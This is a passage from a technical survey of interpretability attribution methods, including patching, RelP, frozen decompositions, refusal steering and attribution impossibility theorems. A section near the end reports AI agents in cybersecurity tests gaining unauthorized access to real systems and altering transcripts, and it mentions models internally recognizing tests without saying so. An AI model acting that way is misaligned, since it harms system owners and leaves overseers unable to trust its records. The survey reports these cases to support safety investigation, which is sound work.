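Components also offset each other when nothing has been removed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 would be exact opposition). When they changed how strongly one layer contributed, the next layer adjusted its correction. A decomposition by direct effects lists the two contributions with opposite signs but doesn't show that one causes the other.

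McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility for the output in such cases lies with the component that acted in the normal run or with those that take over after its removal. An experiment can't answer this on its own, because interventions also hold some things fixed. Even a total effect depends on what the researcher puts in the removed component's place. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) notes that the results also depend on how the researcher defines a component and measures the output. An intervention can therefore test a decomposition only after the researcher has made these choices.

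### Attribution patching and RelP

Suppose the analyst chooses activation patching and lets later components respond. To save runs, researchers often estimate the results with attribution patching. If a is a component's activation on the original prompt, a′ its activation on the other prompt, and M the output score, the estimate is

(a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

The derivative ∂M/∂a is the rate at which the score changes with the activation, measured on the original prompt. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass give estimates for all components at once. Each estimate is accurate if the rate stays roughly constant between a and a′.

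Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replaced the derivative with a coefficient from LRP, at the same computational cost. RelP, short for relevance patching, uses these rules:

- At a normalization layer, it treats the divisor as a constant.
- At an activation function such as Swish, it treats the ratio of output to input as a constant.
- At a matrix of fixed weights, it uses the ordinary derivative.
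- Where an MLP multiplies a gate by a value, it halves the credit passed to each.

Jafari and colleagues also list a rule that freezes attention weights but did not use it in their experiments. They used the halving rule only for Qwen2 and Gemma 2, the models with gates.

They tested both estimates on 100 pairs of prompts from the two-name task, swapping the two names' roles within each pair. The table gives each estimate's correlation with real activation patching.

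| Model | Residual stream: attribution patching | Residual stream: RelP | Attention: attribution patching | Attention: RelP | MLPs: attribution patching | MLPs: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
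| Pythia-410M | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

RelP was more accurate than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons, often by a wide margin for MLPs. In the largest model, Qwen2-7B, it was still better but not very accurate.

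### Why freezing can improve a prediction

Ignoring part of a computation can give a better estimate of a patch's effect because a derivative describes a tiny change, whereas a patch can be large. Suppose the residual stream is (3, 4) and the output is its first coordinate divided by its length, or 0.6. A patch replaces the stream with (−3, 4), so the output becomes −0.6, a change of −1.2. Before the patch, the output's derivative with respect to the first coordinate is 0.128, so attribution patching predicts a change of −6 × 0.128 = −0.77. With the divisor frozen at 5, the prediction is −6/5 = −1.2, which matches the actual change.

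The derivative is misleading because the stream gets shorter as the first coordinate starts to fall, which partly offsets the fall in the output. Attribution patching extrapolates this offset, but by the end the stream is back to its original length. Freezing the divisor works well when the two streams have similar lengths, which is likely if the prompts differ only in the order of two names. It works badly when the length changes. In the earlier example with (3, 0) and (0, 4), removing the second component raised the output by 0.4, but the frozen divisor predicts no change, while the derivative predicts a rise of 0.384.

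The other rules are also right for some patches and wrong for others. Swish turns an input of 2 into 1.76. If a patch sets the input to zero, the output falls by 1.76, as the frozen ratio predicts, whereas the derivative predicts a fall of 2.18. In the film-review example, the derivatives count the product of gate and value twice, so halving them is right if a patch sets both to zero. But if the patch sets only the gate to zero, the derivative correctly predicts a fall of 10, and halving it gives 5.

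Jafari and colleagues suggest that normalization and the unusual role of GPT-2's first MLP explain many of attribution patching's errors. They didn't test their rules separately, so it is unclear how much each helped. Baroni and colleagues found that attribution patching was no more accurate in a GPT-2 without normalization, so the rule for activation functions may account for much of the gain. The results also don't show whether freezing attention weights would help.

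An analyst can also improve the estimate without freezing anything. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a term for how the derivative itself changes along the patch:

(a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a + ½ (a′ − a)ᵀ H (a′ − a)

H is the matrix of second derivatives, and the extra term needs one more backward pass. In the example with (3, 4), adding this term gives −1.60, which overshoots the true value of −1.2. Splitting the patch into two equal steps gives −1.34, and more steps bring the estimate closer. With five steps, the method reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama 3.1 8B. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch. The curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function was almost uncorrelated (0.04) with the curvature of the whole network's response.

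A correction that takes less compute is to run a few real patches and multiply all the estimates by one fitted number. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) found that this removes most of the error in scale, which arises because large patches often have less effect than the derivative predicts. However, a single multiplier can't correct the ranking of the components.

The method used to estimate components' effects can influence which components are selected more than the task does. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared RelP with a version of attribution patching that averages derivatives along the path between two inputs. Across five models and six tasks, the two methods' scores for the same components had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. When each method was used to select the components that mattered for a task, only 23% of the components selected by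 either method were selected by both. The path-averaging method's selections for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. Both methods are meant to approximate activation patching, so at least one must often approximate it badly.

### One robot model where the estimate works and one where it fails

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) tested attribution patching in two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They changed the instructions in five ways, such as replacing a word with a synonym, swapping "left" for "right" or deleting the whole instruction. They used 10,000 steps from recorded demonstrations and measured the error in the predicted movement. For some layers, they compared the estimates with the results of actual activation patching.

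The correlation was 0.95 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.09 in π0.5, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Attribution patching underestimated the effects of most layers in π0.5, especially early ones. When the instruction's direction was reversed, attribution patching predicted almost no effect or a slightly positive one in four layers where the real effect was strongly negative. Leaving out the reversed directions raised the rank correlation only from 0.10 to 0.25.

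GR00T N1.7 has separate attention layers for reading the instruction and images, while the part of π0.5 that generates movements shares its attention with the part that processes the instruction and images. Wulff and Cangelosi treat a link to architecture as a hypothesis, because the models also differ in other ways. They warn against assuming that attribution patching will be reliable in a new architecture. They did not test RelP, so it is unknown whether its frozen terms would have helped in π0.5.

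### Copying a whole state or a learned part of it

Freezing attention weights can also work well for one intervention and badly for another in the same model. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares two ways of patching the residual stream. Whole-state patching copies the entire vector at one place from another run. Distributed alignment search learns a direction, usually with training that rewards a larger change in the answer, and copies only the part of the vector along that direction.

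The learned part often changed the output more than the whole vector did. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain this by splitting a small change in the vector into perpendicular parts. The effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the others change the output in the opposite direction. Suppose switching prompts changes the state by (1, 0), and the output rises by 1 for each unit of either coordinate. Copying the whole state then raises the output by 1. If the learned direction is halfway in angle between (1, 0) and (1, 1), copying only the part along it raises the output by 1.207, and copying the perpendicular part lowers it by 0.207. The learned part has a larger effect than the whole because it raises the second coordinate by 0.354, which switching prompts doesn't change.

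They then froze all later attention weights at their values from the original run. Across 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region in six small models, this removed 10% of the summed effect of whole-state patching and 39% of the summed effect of patching the learned directions. The amount by which the learned directions exceeded whole-state patching fell by 58%. In one film review, copying the whole state at a verb produced 9% of the effect of switching the entire review, while copying only the learned part produced 86%. Freezing attention removed nearly all of that difference.

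On these tasks, a decomposition with frozen attention would therefore be a reasonable guide to whole-state patching but a poor guide to learned interventions. The 0.90 is a total over many tasks, a large share of them grammatical, so attention could still matter much more in a particular prompt, as it did for "Aunt Sally". The excess of the learned directions also isn't good evidence that the model normally relies on attention in this way, because most of it disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the directions to match the effect of whole-state patching instead of rewarding them for a larger effect.

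### Whether patched states ever occur

A more basic objection is that an intervention may put the network into a state that no prompt would produce. Rushing and Nanda point out that training doesn't prepare a model for such states, so some apparent repair may be accidental. Setting a head's output to zero is especially risky. For one head in Pythia-160M, doing so reduced the norm of the final residual stream on every token where the head had the largest direct effects. Replacing the output with one from other text reduced the norm on 91% of those tokens. Rushing and Nanda recommend not setting outputs to zero, freezing the normalization divisor, or patching only selected paths.

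Using real activations doesn't fully solve the problem, because the patched network still combines parts of two runs. In Pythia-410M, Tanyel and Ayvaz copied the states at two words of a film review into another run, which changed the output about 1.2 times as much as switching the whole review did. Frozen decompositions have the same weakness when an analyst uses them to predict a patch's effect, since they combine attention weights from one run with values from another.

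The best reply is to look for the same behavior under milder conditions. Ahmad and colleagues found counterweights while keeping the altered neurons within their natural range of activations, although the combination of those values with the rest of the network's state was still artificial. Patrawala and colleagues observed opposing layers in runs without interventions, and intervened only to check that one layer was responding to the other. Compensation is therefore unlikely to result only from unnatural states, even if they exaggerate it.

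A researcher can avoid artificial combinations completely by replacing the residual stream at every position of a layer with its values from another prompt. From that layer on, the network is in exactly the state that the other prompt produced, so it gives exactly that prompt's output. This happens whichever layer the researcher chooses, so the experiment can't show which component mattered, and finding that out requires mixing the two runs.

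The objection matters less to someone who plans to alter the model, because they want to know how the altered model behaves. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* also found compensation in Pythia-410M when the weights of important heads were stored with only 4 bits each, a common way to shrink a model. The heads stayed active but worked less accurately, and the rest of the network made up for part of the loss. The experiment deliberately used poor compression settings, so the effect may be smaller in practice.

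## Explaining refusals, broken instructions and misinformation

Someone investigating an unsafe output may want to know what carried the information behind it, what selected that information, and what change would have prevented the output. Suppose a model repeats a false claim from a web page. The words of the claim carried the information. A heading such as "Official statement" may have selected it by causing attention heads to attend to the claim instead of a correction further down the page. Deleting the claim, deleting the heading, or filtering the answer could each have prevented the output, although the absence of a filter played no part in the model's computation.

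A decomposition with frozen attention weights can show what carried the information, but it leaves out the heading's effect on where the model attends. To find out whether a change would have prevented the output, someone has to make the change and run the model again. Studies of broken instructions, refusals and misinformation have frozen different parts of the computation, and some of their conclusions depend more than others on which parts were frozen.

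### Saying a forbidden word

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, studied why Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 28 layers (numbered 0 to 27), sometimes says a word that its instructions forbid. Each of the 2,500 prompts had an obvious one-word answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France, and an instruction not to use that word. The model broke this instruction in 5% of samples when the word's probability without the instruction was below 0.2, and in 44% when that probability was at least 0.8.

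Among prompts with a normal probability of at least 0.8, Rana then compared those where the model's most likely answer contained the forbidden word (failures) with the rest (successes). Under direct logit attribution, which freezes the final normalization divisor, the two groups differed in the last layer. The MLP there added 12.4 to the forbidden word's logit in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. Without the instruction, the two groups had nearly identical contributions.

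As in GPT-2, the divisor is frozen, so 12.4 is not the amount by which the logit would fall without the MLP. Each prompt also has its own divisor, which complicates the comparison between the groups. If the MLP wrote 97 units in the word's direction on every prompt, it would contribute 9.7 with a divisor of 10 and 12.4 with a divisor of 7.8. But the smaller divisor would also make attention subtract 1.5 instead of 1.2, whereas Rana found that it subtracted 0.8 in failures. A difference in divisors alone therefore can't explain both results.

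A more serious problem is that these figures cover only the forbidden word's logit. If the MLP raised every candidate word's logit by an extra 2.7, the probabilities would stay the same. The failures are also, by definition, prompts on which the forbidden word scored highest, so some components were likely to show larger contributions to its logit. Rana acknowledges a similar problem with comparing the word's probability between the groups.

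### What the patching tests add

Rana also used activation patching on 250 prompts. Each test ran the prompt with the instruction but, after one layer, replaced the residual stream at the answer's position with its value from the run without the instruction. In successes, patching after layer 27 raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.38. Rana takes the results for layers 20 to 27 as causal evidence that these layers carry the instruction's effect.

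The result for layer 27 would occur in any model. Only the final normalization and the output matrix come after that state, so copying it reproduces the other run's output exactly, as Tanyel and Ayvaz prove. The 0.38 is just the average difference between the two runs.

Making the replacement after layer 25 raised the word's probability by no more than 0.07 in successes, less than a fifth of the full difference. After that replacement, the instruction could affect the answer only if attention heads in layers 26 and 27 read it from other positions. Attention in those two layers was therefore enough to restore most of the suppression, even though direct logit attribution attributes only −1.2 to attention in layer 27.

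The two findings are compatible because direct logit attribution counts what attention writes in the word's direction but omits how attention changes the input to the MLP. The token at the answer's position is the same with and without the instruction, so any effect of the instruction on the MLPs at that position must come through attention. The MLP's smaller contribution in successes could therefore result from what attention brought in.

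Rana found that replacing the attention output of any one layer changed the probability by at most 0.10, which suggests that several layers can deliver the instruction's effect. The evidence supports the conclusion that suppression succeeds or fails in the late layers, but it doesn't show that the MLPs are the cause, because Rana did not test them separately.

Another explanation is that the model fails because it attends more to the word "Paris" in the instruction than to "Do not". This pattern occurred in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes. An earlier version of the paper did not measure how often its proposed signs of failure also occurred in successes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns about this kind of mistake. Its title refers to a brain-scanning experiment in which standard statistics found apparent responses to human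 emotions in a dead salmon. The paper points out that attribution, and even causal analysis, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, and recommends testing each explanation against specific alternatives.

Rana's figures are more useful for deciding how to write the instruction. Adding the instruction made the forbidden word more likely in 27% of failures, compared with 13% of successes. Rana suggests not naming the word, for example by writing "Do not mention any cities", but has not tested this. It would probably not help in the 40% of failures where the instruction lowered the word's probability, but not enough.

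### Why refusal steering barely needs attention weights

Frozen attention explains refusal steering much better. Refusal steering adds a fixed vector to the residual stream to make a model more or less likely to refuse requests. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) studied it in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. Holding all attention weights at their unsteered values reduced steering performance by an average of 8.83%, while doing the same with the value vectors reduced it by 64%. Steering therefore works mostly by changing the information attention heads move, and much less by changing which tokens they attend to.

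This may be because the steering vector's contribution through a head's values is the same whatever the head's attention weights are. Steering adds the same vector at every position, and the weights always add up to 1. For example, a head that gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2 to values of 10 and 5 outputs 9. Adding 3 to both values raises the output to 12. With weights of 0.5 each, the output rises from 7.5 to 10.5, also an increase of 3.

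Steering changes the attention scores too, but part of this change cancels out. Every key changes by the same amount, which shifts all the scores equally and leaves the weights unchanged. Only the change to the query can move attention, and only if it raises some positions' scores more than others. (Normalization and the encoding of word order make the cancellation inexact in a real model.)

*Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes a case where the frozen account fails. Steering applied directly to the queries works by moving attention from some positions to others, and holding the attention weights approximately fixed removed most of its effect.

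The cancellation also doesn't apply when a researcher changes the residual stream at only a few positions, because then only the keys at those positions change. This may partly explain why attention mattered more for the learned directions that Tanyel and Ayvaz patched into one region of a sentence at a time.

The 8.83% is an average of six results that range from 3% for Gemma to 15% for Llama. Cheng and colleagues tested only refusal and note that other concepts may behave differently.

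The result is about steering, so it doesn't show that attention weights are unimportant when a model refuses on its own. Steering supplies the signal to refuse, whereas with an ordinary prompt the model first has to detect what makes the request harmful. If a model refuses to answer "How do I kill a Python process?", why "kill" had more influence than "Python process" could depend on attention in layers before the refusal signal appears, which this experiment did not examine.

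### Tracing false information to its source

A frozen decomposition can also help to choose an intervention, as DePass did in an experiment where Hong and colleagues gave models questions together with false information. They trained a probe, a formula that scores how untruthful a model's internal state looks, and used it to choose which tokens to mask.

They compared two ways of choosing which tokens to mask. Direct masking removes the tokens whose own internal states the probe classifies as untruthful. DePass instead traces the probe's score back to the tokens that contributed most to it, and masks those. Both methods masked the same number of tokens in each prompt. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models on CounterFact, a test of factual completions, and TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test with misleading options.

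| Model and test | No added information | False information | Direct masking | DePass masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, CounterFact | 57.5% | 10.2% | 25.7% | 43.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CounterFact | 60.6% | 3.3% | 16.0% | 59.2% |
| Qwen2 1.5B, CounterFact | 44.0% | 3.5% | 17.8% | 43.3% |
| Llama 2 7B, TruthfulQA | 66.1% | 33.1% | 43.6% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2 1.5B, TruthfulQA | 71.2% | 46.1% | 60.1% | 51.9% |
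| Qwen2 7B, TruthfulQA | 77.2% | 47.3% | 68.4% | 64.9% |

DePass did better than direct masking for all six models on CounterFact and for four of the six on TruthfulQA. Tracing probably helps because attention moves information between positions. In "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome, near the river", the state at "river" may look untruthful because it contains information from "Rome". Direct masking might then remove "river" and leave "Rome" in place.

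DePass held attention weights, normalization divisors and neuron activations fixed when selecting the tokens, but all of these could change when the models answered the masked prompts. The higher accuracy is therefore direct evidence that masking these tokens prevents many wrong answers.

This result is weaker evidence that DePass divides credit correctly, because the comparison did not include masking random tokens or masking tokens chosen with a different rule for dividing credit at neurons. In addition, DePass explains the probe's score rather than the model's answer, and a token could raise the score without affecting the answer.

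Both Qwen2 models did worse with DePass than with direct masking on TruthfulQA, but better on CounterFact. The models' size or architecture therefore can't fully explain the TruthfulQA result. Someone choosing a method for a new model would have to test both methods on the kind of misinformation they expect.

### Attribution in developers' safety assessments

Developers have similar reasons to test an attribution before relying on it. In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner write that researchers in this area usually find which components are active in a transcript, assemble them into attribution graphs, and steer the model with those components to see whether its behavior changes. Attention can change in response to steering, so the test includes effects that the graph leaves out.

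Some audits rely more on reading a model's internal state than on dividing credit for its output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic used before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. One language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. The tool helped auditors diagnose safety-relevant behaviors and revealed cases in which Claude's internal state indicated that it was being tested, although Claude didn't say so.

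The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other interpretability methods and by varying the prompts. A description can show that information was present in the model, but these checks are needed to show that the information affected the output.

Studying how models recognize tests was already a prominent use of interpretability in 2025. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said that Anthropic's work on this problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5 had influenced the direction of Nanda's team. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes that team's move from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving specific safety problems.

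Attribution rules can also affect tools that only display words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present a preliminary version of a tool that lists the concepts a model represents at an intermediate layer. The tool uses LRP instead of ordinary derivatives to calculate how that layer influences later ones. A different choice of frozen terms could change the list, but an investigator who saw only the list would have no sign that the tool involved such a choice.

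On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change in priorities similar to Google DeepMind's (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now favors work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behavior and detecting misalignment that a model does not put into words.

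One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Another is the need to investigate real incidents, which Lindsey says often depends on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which parts of the context drove its decision. The team's newer tools translate internal activity into text and already help monitor models in use, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

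### Explaining real incidents

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had turned off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, and a misconfigured test environment gave them internet access. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

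Configuring the environment correctly would have kept the models off the internet, and we don't need an attribution method to establish that. Saying that a model engaged in motivated reasoning is partly a claim about selection, because it means the model gave too much weight to evidence for continuing. An attribution graph with frozen attention would miss any part of that selection that happened through attention weights.

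Investigators sometimes have no access to a model's internal state. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the words "activation" and "interpretability" never appear in the 91-page report by METR, an independent evaluator. The investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board, and METR could not query the main model involved. METR also found that the agents had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

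The investigators' account of why the agents attacked is therefore based mostly on what the agents wrote. The evidence about what might have prevented the breach is more direct. OpenAI reported that its existing system for monitoring written reasoning was not running at the time, and that if it had been, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got in.

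## Criteria for preferring one decomposition

Researchers have judged the decompositions in these cases by six main criteria. No scheme meets all six, and the table shows which ones each scheme meets.

| Criterion | Requirement | Schemes that meet it | Schemes that don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Attributions add up to the output, or to its difference from a baseline | Integrated gradients, Shapley value, direct logit attribution, DePass, LRP as ε approaches zero | Leave-one-out, total effects, gradient times input |
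| Implementation invariance | Networks that compute the same function get the same attributions | Integrated gradients, Shapley value, leave-one-out | LRP with the equal split, DePass's softmax rule |
| Symmetry | Interchangeable inputs with equal values and baselines get equal credit | Integrated gradients, Shapley value, leave-one-out | Freezing a gate, LRP with the equal split |
| Agreement with interventions | Attributions predict what happens when someone changes part of the network | Leave-one-out for single removals, direct logit attribution if the divisor stays fixed, RelP for many patches between similar prompts | Each of these schemes, for other interventions |
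| Stability | Changes that should not matter leave the attributions nearly the same | UNPACK with its minimum divisor | The proportional rule when contributions nearly cancel, integrated gradients at a normalization layer |
| Fit to a stated question | The output, baseline and frozen terms match what the user wants to know | Frozen attention for what a head carried, query-key attributions for why it attended there | Frozen attention for why a head attended where it did |

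LRP violates symmetry. If a network computes (x₁x₂)x₃ and all three inputs equal 2, splitting each product's relevance equally between its two factors gives the inputs 2, 2 and 4, although they are interchangeable.

Some of the criteria also conflict. In the film-review example, attributions that match the effect of removing each word add up to 20, but complete attributions must add up to 10. No scheme can meet both criteria for a product.

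### What complete and linear attributions can't reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They consider a user who wants to learn from an attribution how the model behaves near the current input, such as whether slightly raising an applicant's credit score would raise or lower the output. If the attribution method is complete and linear, no rule for reading the attribution is guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

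In this theorem, "linear" means only that if a function is a sum of functions of single inputs, each input must get the credit it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both satisfy this.

The theorem concerns two possible behaviors of the model, such as rising and falling. Call a rule's success rate for each behavior the lowest probability with which it recognizes that behavior, across all models that show it. Then

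success rate for rising + success rate for falling ≤ 1.

Random guessing already achieves a total of 1. The result requires that some of the baseline lie outside the neighborhood the user asks about, and that the class of possible models be rich enough to combine either behavior near the input with simple straight-line behavior elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

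The proof is easiest to follow with one input. Suppose its value is 3, the baseline is 0, and the user cares about values between 2 and 4. Completeness fixes the attribution at f(3) − f(0), whatever the function does between those points. Now take two functions:

- The first rises in a straight line from −2 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 2, and then equals x.
- The second rises in a straight line from −2 at x = 0 to 4 at x = 2, and then equals 6 − x.

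Two functions of one input can both equal 3 at the input and −2 at the baseline, so both get an attribution of 5, even though raising the input from 3 raises the first function and lowers the second. A rule that outputs "rising" 80% of the time when given an attribution of 5 is right about the first function 80% of the time and about the second only 20% of the time. Changing the functions' value at the baseline produces the same problem for any other attribution. If the model has more inputs, we can use the same two functions and let the other inputs have no effect, because linearity reduces the problem to one input.

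Frozen decompositions have a similar limit. At x = 2, freezing the ratio of output to input gives x the same credit for x³ as for 4x, even though their slopes differ there.

The theorem leaves several options open. The ordinary gradient correctly predicts the model's local behavior if the change to the input is small enough. Attributions also work for linear models, and could work for other restricted classes of models. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times with different values of the input. The theorem also doesn't count against using an attribution to divide up the difference from a baseline, which is a different task.

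The theorem gives worst-case success rates, so it doesn't show that attributions mislead for a typical network. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied average performance. For a simple family of functions, axⁿ − x with the coefficient a drawn at random, they proved that the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope in 25% to 50% of cases. They also trained ten networks on each of several standard datasets and tested integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used family of methods based on Shapley values. Both methods were close to random guessing at finding which direction to move an input and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to it. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did better on tabular data, but on images every method performed about the same as guessing.

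### Rankings that change when someone retrains the model

A different impossibility result concerns models that training could have produced instead. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of correlated inputs can have all three of these properties:

- Faithful: if one input has a higher importance score than another in a given model, it ranks higher.
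- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model the training procedure might produce.
- Complete: the ranking decides every pair of inputs, with no ties.

"Complete" here does not mean adding up to the output. The importance scores are averages over a whole dataset, not shares of a single output.

The theorem assumes that, for any two inputs in a correlated group, training can produce one model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second. Take a loan model that uses both annual income and the debt-to-income ratio. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say income. A stable ranking must then put income first for every model. But some training runs produce a model that relies more on the debt-to-income ratio, and a faithful ranking must put that ratio first for that model, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful at once.

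Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. In one breast cancer dataset, a pair of correlated inputs swapped places in 48% of comparisons between retrained models, close to the 50% expected by chance. How much a model favors one correlated input over another depends on the type of model. In boosted trees, where each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, the first input chosen keeps an advantage. In random forests, which train their trees independently, the advantage shrinks as the number of trees grows.

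An analyst can avoid the contradiction by giving up stability and explaining one model, or by giving up completeness and reporting ties. Caraker and colleagues favor averaging the scores over many retrained models, which gives interchangeable inputs equal scores. They report that averaging over 25 models brings the rate of reversals below 1%. The contradiction does not arise if the inputs are uncorrelated, if training always produces the same model, or if the training method is designed to favor certain inputs.

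The result has little bearing on explanations of one fixed network, such as the attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The theorem does not rule out a faithful and complete ranking for that network. It also does not explain why integrated gradients and the Shapley value disagree about a·b², because that case involves only one function. Averaging over retrained models describes what a training procedure tends to produce, and it could misdescribe the model that a bank uses. Training 25 copies of a large language model would also be far too expensive.

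(Caraker and colleagues summarize the earlier theorem as proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist. This is wrong, because integrated gradients and the Shapley value have both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues ruled out a reliable inference from the attribution, not the attribution itself.)

Even for one type of model, stability also depends on the attribution method. *Position* (2026) argues that a claim about stable explanations should always name the method, just as a claim of statistical significance should name the test.

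### Tests of faithfulness that prefer different explanations

If axioms don't settle the choice, researchers can test which explanation describes the model's behavior most accurately. They call this property faithfulness, but they measure it in several ways. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compared eight tests and proved that any two of the following three can rank the same explanations in opposite orders:

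- Comprehensiveness removes the inputs that the explanation names. A larger fall in the model's score is better.
- Sufficiency keeps only the named inputs. A smaller fall is better.
- Infidelity changes the inputs in many ways, uses the attributions to predict each change in the score, and averages the squared errors. A lower result is better.

Suppose a film review contains the words "must", "see" and "fun". The phrase "must see" adds 8 to the score and "fun" adds 5, for a total of 13. Neither "must" nor "see" adds anything alone. In one explanation the most important word is "must", and in another it is "fun". The first explanation does better on comprehensiveness, because removing "must" lowers the score by 8 and removing "fun" lowers it by only 5. The second does better on sufficiency, because keeping only "fun" leaves a score of 5 and keeping only "must" leaves 0.

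Both test results are correct. The model depended more on "must", but "fun" gave more support by itself. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the same explanation amounts to a different claim under each such test. More precise measurements would not make the results agree, so a researcher has to justify the choice of test by how people will use the explanation.

How much weight a good benchmark result deserves depends on what the benchmark tests. If a method does well when researchers remove its top-ranked words, those words may still not be enough to produce the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites earlier work which found that a method ranked highest by one popular test often came last in another.

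Some tests are more useful for rejecting methods than for ranking them. One such test replaces a network's trained weights with random ones and checks whether the explanation changes. An explanation that stays the same can't describe what the network learned. Guided backpropagation failed this test, while integrated gradients and LRP with the epsilon rule passed. But passing doesn't show that a method divides credit correctly, and two methods that disagree can both pass.

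### Sparse features and causal tests

Agreement between attribution methods isn't good evidence of faithfulness either. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) studied features from a sparse autoencoder at one layer of GPT-2 Small. They trained two kinds of probe on these features to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and attributed each probe's output to the features with several methods. They then increased the activation of 116 features, one at a time, and measured how much more strongly GPT-2 favored "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

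SHAP scores had only weak rank correlations with the size of these effects, 0.26 for a linear probe and 0.28 for a small neural network. They did not predict the direction of the effects (correlations of −0.05 and −0.16, neither statistically significant). Yet for the neural network probe, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input agreed with each other much better, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80.

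Only 6 of the 15 correlations with causal effects remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and even this count overstates the evidence for attribution methods. Three of the six come from SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input on the linear probe, where the three methods give identical scores. A fourth comes from the probe's own weights, which predicted the direction of the effects better than any attribution method, with a correlation of 0.41.

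These results are a reason not to treat the attributions as causes of GPT-2's behavior, but they don't show that the methods calculated the wrong shares. The attributions explain the probe's output, whereas the interventions measured changes in GPT-2's word choice. A feature could help the probe classify a review as positive but have little effect on whether GPT-2 outputs "wonderful". Intervening on the features and measuring the probe's output would distinguish this explanation from an error in the shares.

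Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew which features should matter. When they added a phrase that expressed a sentiment, the methods distinguished the affected features from others fairly well, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they deleted a sentiment word, the score was 0.52. This fits the earlier example of a neuron switched off by one of its inputs, because a decomposition of what is present gives little information about what is absent.

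### Methods that measure different things

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work, and 21 said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Nearly all of them thought the numbers from different methods were not directly comparable. They worried instead when methods disagreed about which inputs were most important, how to rank them, or whether an input raised or lowered the output.

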